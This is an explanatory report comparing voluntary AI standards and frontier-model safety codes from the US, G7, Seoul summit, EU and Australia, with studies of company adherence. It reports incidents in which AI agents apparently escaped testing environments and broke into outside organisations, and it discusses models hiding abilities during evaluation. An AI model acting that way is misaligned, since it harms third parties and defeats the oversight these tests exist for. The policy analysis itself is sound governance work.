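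A vendor can also download an open-weight model instead of renting one. It then has a licence but usually no negotiated contract, named contact or promise of support. The developer may not know that the vendor exists, so it can't warn the vendor about a fault. It also can't recall a copy already on the vendor's computers.

The frameworks deal only briefly with open-source AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells providers and users of open-source AI to consider its specific risks. The UK government and ETSI note that some developer duties apply less to open-source models, but neither lists those duties in the main text.

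The standards are more helpful about companies that download a model. If a model has poor documentation or security, an operator that uses it has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risks and add its own safeguards. Developers and operators also have to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use, rather than rely on the original developer's published scores. Model developers have to publish a digital fingerprint of each component they release, so that a company that downloads it can check that nobody has altered its copy.

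In practice, most of the duties move to whoever downloads the model. This is hard on a small company, but gives it some control. The vendor can test the model as often as it likes and keep the same version for years, while a model rented from a provider may change without warning. If the vendor finds that the model marks down applicants with career gaps, it can retrain its own copy without waiting for anyone else.

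NewCo's position depends on who downloaded the model. If the vendor did, NewCo still has a contract with the vendor and should ask for the same tests as before. If one of NewCo's own staff downloaded a free model and built the CV tool, NewCo has no vendor to ask and would have to test, secure and repair the tool itself. With only 80 CVs to review, NewCo should probably have staff read them instead of taking on that work.

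## Voluntary codes for developers of the most capable models

The AI company that trained the model behind NewCo's chatbot has problems that NewCo does not. Suppose it is training a stronger model, which its own researchers will use for some months before it sells access to thousands of software firms, and it worries that the model may be able to break into other organisations' computers. Since 2023, governments have drawn up several voluntary codes for companies in this position. The earliest contain little more than a promise to test for such dangers, while the EU's 2025 code sets out a procedure with thresholds, deadlines and reports to a regulator.

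### Why a general list is a poor fit

Much of the 2024 standard depends on knowing what a system is for. NewCo's chatbot will talk about parcels and discounts, so NewCo can list the people the chatbot might harm and write a criterion for each harm. The AI company can't do this for its model, because its future customers haven't yet thought of most of the uses.

A general-purpose model can also be dangerous because it works well. A model that can find and repair flaws in software can usually find flaws to exploit too, so a high score on a programming test may also indicate skill at hacking. Developers therefore look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if someone misused them or the model used them on its own. The usual examples are helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and evading human control.

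The hardest problem is that harm can come before deployment, which is when the 2024 standard expected a company to decide whether its system was safe enough. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. A rule requiring tests before deployment would not have prevented such incidents, because the tests caused them.

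Thieves can also steal a model's weights before its release. While an AI company's own researchers are the model's only users, the company is both developer and deployer, and it has no customers who could ask for its test results.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Other companies joined later. The commitments covered only generative models more powerful overall than already released models such as GPT-4.

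The first commitment was to red-team models, using both staff and outside experts, for all major public releases. The companies agreed to give priority to several dangers:

- help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- the ability to find and exploit flaws in software
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- the ability of a model to copy itself
- bias and discrimination

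The AI company in the example would therefore have security experts check whether its model could break into a network. But the commitments set no minimum amount of testing and no level at which a model is too capable. The company could discover that its model was very good at breaking into networks, release it anyway and still keep this promise. It would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, but could leave out details too dangerous to disclose.

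The testing promise also covered only public releases, so it did not apply to models used only by a company's own researchers. For unreleased models, the companies mainly promised to protect the weights against theft by outsiders or their own staff.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questions

In October 2023, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems. They named it after Hiroshima, where their leaders had begun the process in May. Its 11 actions cover subjects such as security, incident reports, marking AI-generated content and protecting personal data.

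The G7 asked for testing at more stages of a model's life than the White House had. Under the first action, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before release and after it, using internal and independent external tests. The AI company should therefore start testing its model's hacking skills during training. The G7's list of dangers is similar to the White House's but also includes models that train other models. The company still decides which tests are "appropriate", and the G7 set no test result that would oblige it to stop.

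The code also included no way to see who was following it. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a voluntary reporting framework to provide one. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. One question concerns how a company tests, for example by red teaming, whether a system is fit to move beyond development.

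This questionnaire sets no minimum standard, so a company can answer the question about testing by saying that two employees spend an afternoon trying to make each model misbehave. Publishing the answers still has some value, because researchers can compare them and a consumer regulator could act against a company that gives a false one.

### Seoul and the "intolerable" risk

The companies that signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to decide in advance what would make them stop. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, among them OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and more had joined by February 2025. They repeated much of the White House list, including red teaming and protection of weights, and added three things:

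1. Each company would publish a safety framework that explains how it measures severe risks.
2. The framework would define the thresholds at which those risks become "intolerable" unless the company reduces them.
3. If the company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as the UK government summarised the promise.

The word "develop" means that a company might have to abandon a model during training. The signatories also agreed to assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate".

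Each company sets its own thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Tech Monitor reported that the companies had not agreed on a common, precise definition. They were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed the deadline. In Seoul, 27 countries also agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the Paris summit ended without any.

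Even a clear threshold does not settle how hard the company has to test. Suppose the company builds a set of practice networks and decides that the risk is intolerable if the model can break into more than 10 per cent of them. The model succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts on each network. If the testers allow one attempt per network, the model will probably stay below the threshold. But a real attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The company could therefore report about 5 or 64 per cent for the same model, depending on how many attempts it allows, which the Seoul commitments do not cover.

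Better tools, more computing time or better instructions could raise the score further. Testers call the work of bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation". A company that does it badly will underestimate the danger, and pressure to release a model gives a company a reason not to do it well.

### How the EU attached a voluntary code to a law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but it covers legally binding duties. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The article does not specify what a good evaluation consists of, and the code describes one way to carry out these duties.

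A provider can sign the code and follow it to show that it complies with the Act, or it can refuse to sign and prove compliance by other means. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. There is no deadline for signing, according to its *General FAQ*.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. A company that departs from the code has not automatically broken the law, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complies. The Texan defence described earlier also rewards companies for following a voluntary framework, but a company uses the defence after a violation. The EU code helps a company and its regulator agree beforehand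 on what compliance looks like.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities under the EU code

Samwald and colleagues named four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For the AI company's hacking test, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. **Define tiers of risk.** The company describes levels of hacking ability that it can measure, including at least one that its model has not reached. It explains which levels it would accept and why.
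2. **Choose trigger points.** It decides when to run lighter tests during development, for instance each time it has used a certain amount of computing power for training.
3. **Run full evaluations before release.** The testers must try to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve, and watch for a model that hides its abilities. A single attempt per network would therefore be hard to defend.
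4. **Bring in independent evaluators.** The company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.
5. **Compare the results with the tiers.** The company allows a safety margin for errors in the tests and for later improvements. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back, and then assesses it again.
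6. **Report.** It sends the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report with its results and its reasons for going ahead.

The company must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

This is far more precise than the Seoul commitments, but Samwald and colleagues set no maximum score on a hacking test. The company chooses its own tiers, much as ManufaxCo chose a recall of 0.9 for its hazard detector. The main difference is that a regulator will read the company's reasons and can object to them. A fixed score would have gone out of date quickly, since developers keep making models more capable and the tests harder.

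### From 18 commitments to 12

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, listed two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and 16 more for those whose models pose systemic risk. The final code still has two for all providers, one on transparency and one on copyright, but only ten for providers of systemic-risk models.

Much of the missing material was moved elsewhere in the code, as happened when Australia merged ten guardrails into six practices. The third draft had separate commitments on independent assessors and on protection for employees who report problems. The final code puts most of the rules on outside evaluators in an appendix and includes the promise not to retaliate against employees in a measure on the company's risk culture.

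Two earlier changes affected content more. The drafters removed key performance indicators, which outsiders could have used to judge how well a company was keeping each commitment, and strengthened the reporting duties instead. They warned readers not to expect indicators in the final version. As a result, the AI Office gets more reporting from companies but has fewer figures to check them against.

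The drafters also narrowed the list of risks that companies have to assess. The list in the first draft, of November 2024, included large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, this was only a risk for companies to consider. The change is defensible because discrimination usually depends on how a deployer uses a model, and the EU has separate rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. But the EU has since delayed those rules, so for now the change leaves a larger gap than the drafters probably expected.

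### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some signatories are smaller firms that are unlikely to train a systemic-risk model, so the safety chapter has little practical effect on them.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list. It refused to sign in July 2025, on the grounds that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list either. All of them still have to obey the Act if they put their models on the European market.

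A company that refuses to sign the code is therefore still bound by the law, so partial signatures are less of a problem than they would be in a purely voluntary scheme. If xAI had accepted only half of the Seoul commitments, nothing would have covered the other half.

### Where enforcement stands

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), from the legal publisher SCL, also dates enforcement to 2026 for new models and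 2027 for existing ones.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

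OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code. According to Bot Mutiny's account of a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered about their hacking incidents insufficient, so signing evidently does not spare a company from questions.

It is less clear whether the Act covers what happened. Its duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, so a company could argue that they don't cover a model it was still testing or never meant to release. Soares found that legal experts disagree about how far the powers extend. The code's trigger points cover testing during development, but a company that never plans to sell a model in Europe has less reason to use them.

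The EU also has few people to check all this, with 36 in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026). By early December, the known enforcement steps against these developers were requests for information, not fines.

### America's voluntary 30 days

In the United States, President Trump chose a different method, early access for the government. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains the order, which he signed on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to do two things within 60 days:

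- Develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
- Design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners.

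An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, Lawfare reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had already been voluntarily letting a Commerce Department centre test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The order gave the central decision to the NSA instead of this civilian centre.

Unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, the order adds an outside judgement on the AI company's hacking test. But the threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The threshold is also classified, so the company can't plan around it unless an agency tells it the result. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

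The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

### Was it really voluntary?

Trump stated in the order that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according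 to Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

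The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. Conner thinks a company that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market can't freely refuse a request to delay its own. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but the argument has supporters elsewhere. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a writer who had predicted an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed the order saw the June events as confirmation.

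Defenders of the administration can fairly reply that the voluntary framework did not yet exist in June, so the Commerce Department cannot have been punishing Anthropic for breaking it. Export controls are also a separate legal power, which the government could have used without the order. OpenAI agreed to the delay, and Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

These replies show that the order did not legally create a licence, but companies may still have felt unable to refuse. OpenAI described its plans to the government, held back its launch when asked and released the model widely after getting approval, which is close to how a licence works. But two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system, and while the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot check whether later releases followed the same pattern.

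This arrangement is worse for developers than an ordinary licence in one respect, because under a licensing law a company would normally know what it has to prove, how long the decision will take and how to appeal. Conner wants Congress to let the government restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but with public disclosure and court review. Under the EU code, a company at least knows what its regulator expects, even though the fines are larger than anything in Trump's order.

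### One test in seven documents

The AI company's hacking test looks very different under each document. The table includes the 2025 Australian guidance for comparison.

| Document | What the company does | Who sets the threshold? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Red-teams models for major public releases | Nobody | It reports on the model's capabilities and limits |
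| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Tests throughout the model's life, with outside help | Nobody | It takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk |
| OECD framework, 2025 | Describes its tests in public | Nobody | Nothing specific |
| Seoul, 2024 | Assesses the risk before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The company | It reduces the risk or does not develop or deploy the model |
| EU code, 2025 | Runs light tests at trigger points and full evaluations before release | The company, which gives its reasons to the AI Office | It adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back |
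| US order, 2026 | May give the government up to 30 days' early access | The NSA director, in secret | The government helps choose who gets the model first |
| Australian guidance, 2025 | Runs tests that become more demanding as the model improves | Nobody | The accountable person decides whether to deploy |

On this subject, the Australian guidance is closer to the White House commitments of 2023 than to the EU code published three months earlier. The National AI Centre set no threshold or trigger points and gave no advice on elicitation. An Australian developer could follow the guidance and still use the one-attempt test that gives a score of 5 per cent.

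The centre had reason to be brief, because few if any Australian companies train frontier models and most readers would have had no use for a long procedure. It could still have referred the few who need one to the EU code, which anyone can read and follow without signing. Australia's planned law would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, so the government will have to decide how much of that procedure to make binding.

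## Whether organisations follow voluntary standards

A company that claims to follow a voluntary standard may mean that it has publicly endorsed the standard, written a policy based on it, carried out the practices, or reduced the harm that the practices are supposed to prevent. It can do each of these without doing the next.

| Stage | At NewCo | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
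| Endorsing the standard | The website states that NewCo supports the government's guidance | The website |
| Writing a policy | A document requires staff to test the chatbot for bias before launch | The document |
| Carrying out the practice | Staff run the 500 pairs of test conversations | Dated test records |
| Reducing harm | Fewer customers get unfair offers than if NewCo had skipped the test | Customers' offers, and an estimate of what would have happened without the test |

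The main studies of AI standards cover the first three stages, mostly using what companies report about themselves, and none estimates the fourth.

### What Australian organisations report

The best evidence on deployers comes from market research firm Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which the National AI Centre sponsored. In April and May 2025, Fifth Quadrant used an online business panel to survey 418 people who run or strongly influence their organisation's AI strategy. All their organisations had at least 20 employees and were using AI or introducing it, so the results do not cover the smallest businesses, which are the great majority in Australia.

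The survey covered 45 practices, which Fifth Quadrant matched to the ten guardrails of the 2024 standard. Each organisation got two points for each practice it had carried out, one for each it planned and none for the rest. Fifth Quadrant then grouped the practices into five subjects, including fairness and transparency, and gave each subject equal weight in a score out of 100.

The average score was 43. Fifth Quadrant classed 12 per cent of organisations as "leading" (70 or more), 23 per cent as "implementing" (50 to 69), 48 per cent as "developing" (25 to 49) and 17 per cent as "emerging" (below 25). On average, leading organisations had carried out 32 or 33 of the 45 practices.

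The scores are hard to interpret because organisations earn points for practices they have only planned. An organisation that planned all 45 practices and had carried out none would score 50, enough for the "implementing" group, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the work is done. Organisations in that group had, however, carried out 18 or 19 practices on average.

The share of leading organisations rose from 8 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent, while the average score fell by one point. Fifth Quadrant lengthened its list of practices from 38 to 45 between the two surveys. Even if the list had not changed, this rise would be only borderline evidence of a real improvement, given the size of the samples.

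About half the organisations surveyed (49 per cent) had thoroughly documented how they developed their AI, but only 34 per cent regularly tested it rigorously and only 25 per cent had given people clear roles in its responsible use. Only 21 per cent had checked a vendor's performance claims before using a model whose workings they couldn't fully see, making this the least common practice. More than two-thirds of organisations used AI from outside vendors. Many companies in NewCo's position therefore seem to accept vendors' claims without checking them, although much of the 2024 standard's advice was about procurement.

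The survey also shows a gap between policy and practice. In the emerging group, 81 per cent of organisations said they had AI standards or guidelines in place, yet on average they had carried out only four or five of the 45 practices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organisations were adopting responsible AI policies, but that this work was not keeping pace with the spread of AI.

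Organisations with 20 to 99 employees scored 40 on average, compared with 47 for those with at least 1,000. The smaller organisations had carried out 13 practices and the larger ones 16. These gaps are smaller than one might expect, given that large organisations have much more money and staff. The National AI Centre has cited falling confidence among smaller organisations as a reason to simplify its guidance. The 2025 report gives confidence by maturity group, not by number of employees, so it can't be used to check that claim.

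### 78 per cent against 29 per cent

A well-known comparison comes from the previous edition, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024). On average, 78 per cent of respondents agreed with each of eight favourable statements about their organisation's AI, while 29 per cent had carried out each of eight related practices. For example, 69 per cent agreed that they had robust ways to minimise unfair treatment, but only 35 per cent had chosen measures of fairness for their systems.

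Husic, the industry minister at the time, said in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* that 78 per cent of businesses believed they used AI safely and responsibly, but were correct in only 29 per cent of cases. The survey behind these figures cannot support that claim, because the two figures are averages over different questions and neither shows how many of the confident organisations were wrong.

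The paired questions also don't always match. Fifth Quadrant compared the statement "Our AI systems comply with relevant privacy and security regulations" with whether the organisation had reported security vulnerabilities in its AI. A company that had found no vulnerabilities would have none to report, but could still be complying with the regulations.

Applying the same method to the 2025 results gives 80 per cent agreement and 29 per cent practice, so the gap is stable, at least when Fifth Quadrant asks a similar panel the same questions.

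In 2025 Fifth Quadrant also compared confidence with practice for nine of the guardrails. The largest gap was in human oversight, where 58 per cent of respondents rated their organisation 8 or more out of 10, but only 23 per cent had specific controls for self-learning or autonomous systems. Many organisations may not have such systems, and 37 per cent had a broader practice in place, giving people a way to intervene in critical AI decisions. Using that figure would cut the gap from 35 points to 21.

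The report's second-largest gap between confidence and practice, 33 points for testing and monitoring, appears to be an arithmetical error. Confidence was 54 per cent for testing and 56 per cent for monitoring, while 34 and 31 per cent had carried out the matching practices. The average difference is about 23 points, which would make the gap smaller than those for data governance, complaints and accountability.

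Organisations probably overrate themselves, because their confidence exceeds their practice for every guardrail compared. But the size of the gap depends heavily on which practice the researchers choose.

### Can a survey like this be trusted?

Respondents had reasons to exaggerate. Many were responsible for the work they were describing, and most people would rather tick "implemented" than admit that their company has never tested its chatbot. Fifth Quadrant did not ask for documents. An executive may also not know what happens, which can raise or lower a score. NewCo's score could be too low, for example, if its head of sales did not know that the software firm tests the chatbot every month.

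The survey's closest measure of the fourth stage, reducing harm, is a question about what organisations had gained from AI standards. Of those that had any, 52 per cent chose "increased operational efficiency and reduced risk". That answer combines two benefits, so a company could choose it because the chatbot had saved money. The respondents were also again judging their own work.

Fifth Quadrant does not appear to have published a 2026 edition, but it has since released results from an online version of the questionnaire that any organisation could complete. Its *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports an average score of 44 across nearly 250 organisations. The firm argued that this is a fair estimate for the country because two samples had averages within a point of each other.

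The two samples had similar averages, but this could easily be a coincidence because the groups were so different. In the online group, 31 per cent were emerging and 21 per cent were leading, compared with 17 and 12 per cent in the panel. The online group had also chosen to take part, and 53 per cent had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, compared with 28 per cent of the panel.

The online results still show the same weakness as the panel's. Only 20 per cent of those organisations had robust ways to detect unintended effects and declining performance once a system was in use, and 21 per cent had a remedy for members of the public whom their AI had harmed. NewCo would need both practices after launch.

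### Scoring the White House commitments

Researchers can study the large developers by reading what the companies publish instead of sending them a questionnaire. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

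The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. On the central promise to red-team their models, seven companies had published enough evidence of internal testing, and eight had published enough evidence of external testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their tests covered all the dangers on the White House's list.

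This method measures public evidence of a practice, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. The difference matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero according to the paper's main text. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, apparently because Palantir's score is zero in the text and 100 per cent in the table of results.

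High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but that average includes full marks for the half that made no models producing either. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, took the top six places. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The forum may have helped its members keep their commitments, but they are also large AI developers with more staff to write safety reports. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already matched how the first seven worked. If so, some companies may have scored well for things they would have done without signing.

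### Tracking the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments are easier to check at the second stage, because each company promised to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers 20 signatories. Twelve had published a framework and six had not. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of the six may have published one since, but Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026.

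Publishing a framework is a minimal requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

The researchers applied a stricter standard than the one the companies had signed, so these low scores don't show that the companies broke their promises. The scores also don't measure what the companies do in practice, and a developer with a vague framework may have an excellent security team. However, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was one of the weakest areas and also central to the Seoul promise. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how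 to measure them.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion. This weakens the claim that stricter promises are impractical, since at least one company has already made each of them. It is less conclusive about whether a company could keep all of them at once, because none has tried.

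### A promise that changes

The most recent broad assessment of these companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in July 2026, using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

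These grades combine evidence on the first three stages. Some indicators cover endorsements, such as signing the EU code, and others cover written frameworks and the tests a company has run. The experts also considered safety benchmark scores and reported incidents, which are closer to the fourth stage but do not show how much harm a standard prevented. Each expert could decide how to weight the indicators within a subject, and not every expert graded every subject. Two companies could therefore get the same grade for different reasons. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company may lose credit for disagreeing with a policy proposal.

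The institute surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded, and otherwise used mainly public documents. It could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were true. The grades are best read as informed opinions about a lot of evidence, most of which the companies control.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

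Adherence is hard to score when companies change their own frameworks. Suppose a company sets its threshold under the Seoul commitments at breaking into 10 per cent of practice networks, then raises it to 30 per cent when its model reaches 9. The model has never crossed the threshold, and a researcher who compares the company's conduct with its current framework would find nothing wrong. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. They noted that outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a retreat without a record of the changes and the reasons for them.

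In their reports to the OECD on the Hiroshima code, companies describe how they identify risks, test systems, govern their work and mark AI-generated content. Perset and Fialho Esposito compared the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). The OECD does not score the reports or check the answers against internal records, so they show what companies are willing to state in public and are only indirect evidence of what they do.

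### What happened in the chemical industry

None of these studies compares companies that signed with similar companies that did not. Researchers have made this comparison for Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the American chemical industry's main trade association launched in 1988. The industry wanted to regain public trust after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to commit to codes of practice on subjects such as pollution and accident prevention, but in the early years the programme did not require anyone outside the industry to certify that they followed the codes.

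The best-known study is *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by King and Lenox. They could compare members with non-members because federal law required both to report their toxic emissions. Using data from 1987 to 1996, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business.

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and found that members tended to pollute more than comparable non-members. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Emissions were falling across the industry, so anyone studying only members might have wrongly attributed their improvement to the programme. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the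 reputation of membership and leave the work to others.

Companies chose whether to join, and if those under the most pressure did so, their slower progress might reflect harder problems rather than a useless programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. Their result was less favourable to the programme, with membership estimated to have raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

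The same two researchers got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that the programme had reduced members' accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that companies have their own reasons to follow the safety codes, because an explosion destroys their own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

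If that explanation is right, voluntary AI standards may work better for some harms than for others. NewCo will want to fix a chatbot that promises every customer a 90 per cent discount, because the error costs it money. It has less financial reason to fix a hiring tool that slightly underrates women, because it would notice little of the cost.

The comparison with AI is limited because chemical companies had decades of experience in measuring emissions, and the trade association's codes were quite different from guidance on testing a language model. The studies also cover the years before the association introduced outside certification, so they offer little evidence about voluntary standards with independent checks. The most important difference for researchers is that nobody requires all deployers to report how often their AI systems harm people, so researchers lack the data to use King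 and Lenox's method.

### A trial that could measure harm

Researchers could produce their own data by recruiting several hundred companies of about NewCo's size that are each about to launch a customer chatbot. They would randomly choose half to get immediate help with the 2025 guidance, such as templates and a few days with an adviser, and give the others the same help a year later. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be similar in size, skill and enthusiasm.

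Six months after launch, testers who don't know which company is in which group send every chatbot the same enquiries, with the companies' permission. They ask about returns, try to get unsafe advice, and run pairs of conversations that differ only in the customer's gender. The researchers decide in advance what counts as a serious fault. They also compare complaints and refunds between the groups, since real customers may find problems that the testers missed.

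Researchers testing whether an adviser helps companies follow a voluntary standard should compare all the companies offered help, including those that ignored the adviser, with all the companies that were not. If they counted only the companies that completed the work, they would be comparing diligent companies with average ones.

The number of companies a trial needs depends on how much the guidance helps. If 40 per cent of chatbots had a serious fault without the guidance and 25 per cent had one with it, a trial with about 150 companies in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the guidance reduced the share only to 35 per cent, the trial would need nearly 1,500 in each group. A small trial that found no difference would therefore not prove the guidance useless.

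The trial would have other weaknesses. The guidance is public, so companies in the second group could read it and start early, which would make the help look less effective than it is. Companies that volunteer may also be more careful than others. And the trial would measure the combined effect of the guidance and an adviser, while most companies have only the guidance on a web page.

Such a trial is unrealistic for frontier developers because there are too few companies to divide into groups and the most important harms are too rare to measure. Outside evaluators could instead run the same tests on every company's models each year, whether or not the company had signed a code, and publish how the results changed. This could show whether signatories' safeguards were improving faster than others', though with a dozen companies, one unusual result could change the conclusion.

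A much cheaper study could improve the evidence on the third stage. Fifth Quadrant could ask a random 50 of its next respondents for proof of five practices, such as a dated test report or the name of the accountable manager. The survey would deserve more trust if 40 could provide proof of the practices they had ticked, but readers would have reason to discount the scores if only 15 could or if most refused.

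## When voluntary standards are enough and when law is needed

No study has measured how much harm a voluntary AI standard prevents, so governments have had to choose between guidance and law on weaker evidence. Australia's government has changed its approach several times since 2024. The case for each choice rests on four premises, most of which are true of only some AI systems.

### The case for voluntary standards

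People who prefer voluntary standards argue that:

1. General law already covers most of the harm that AI does.
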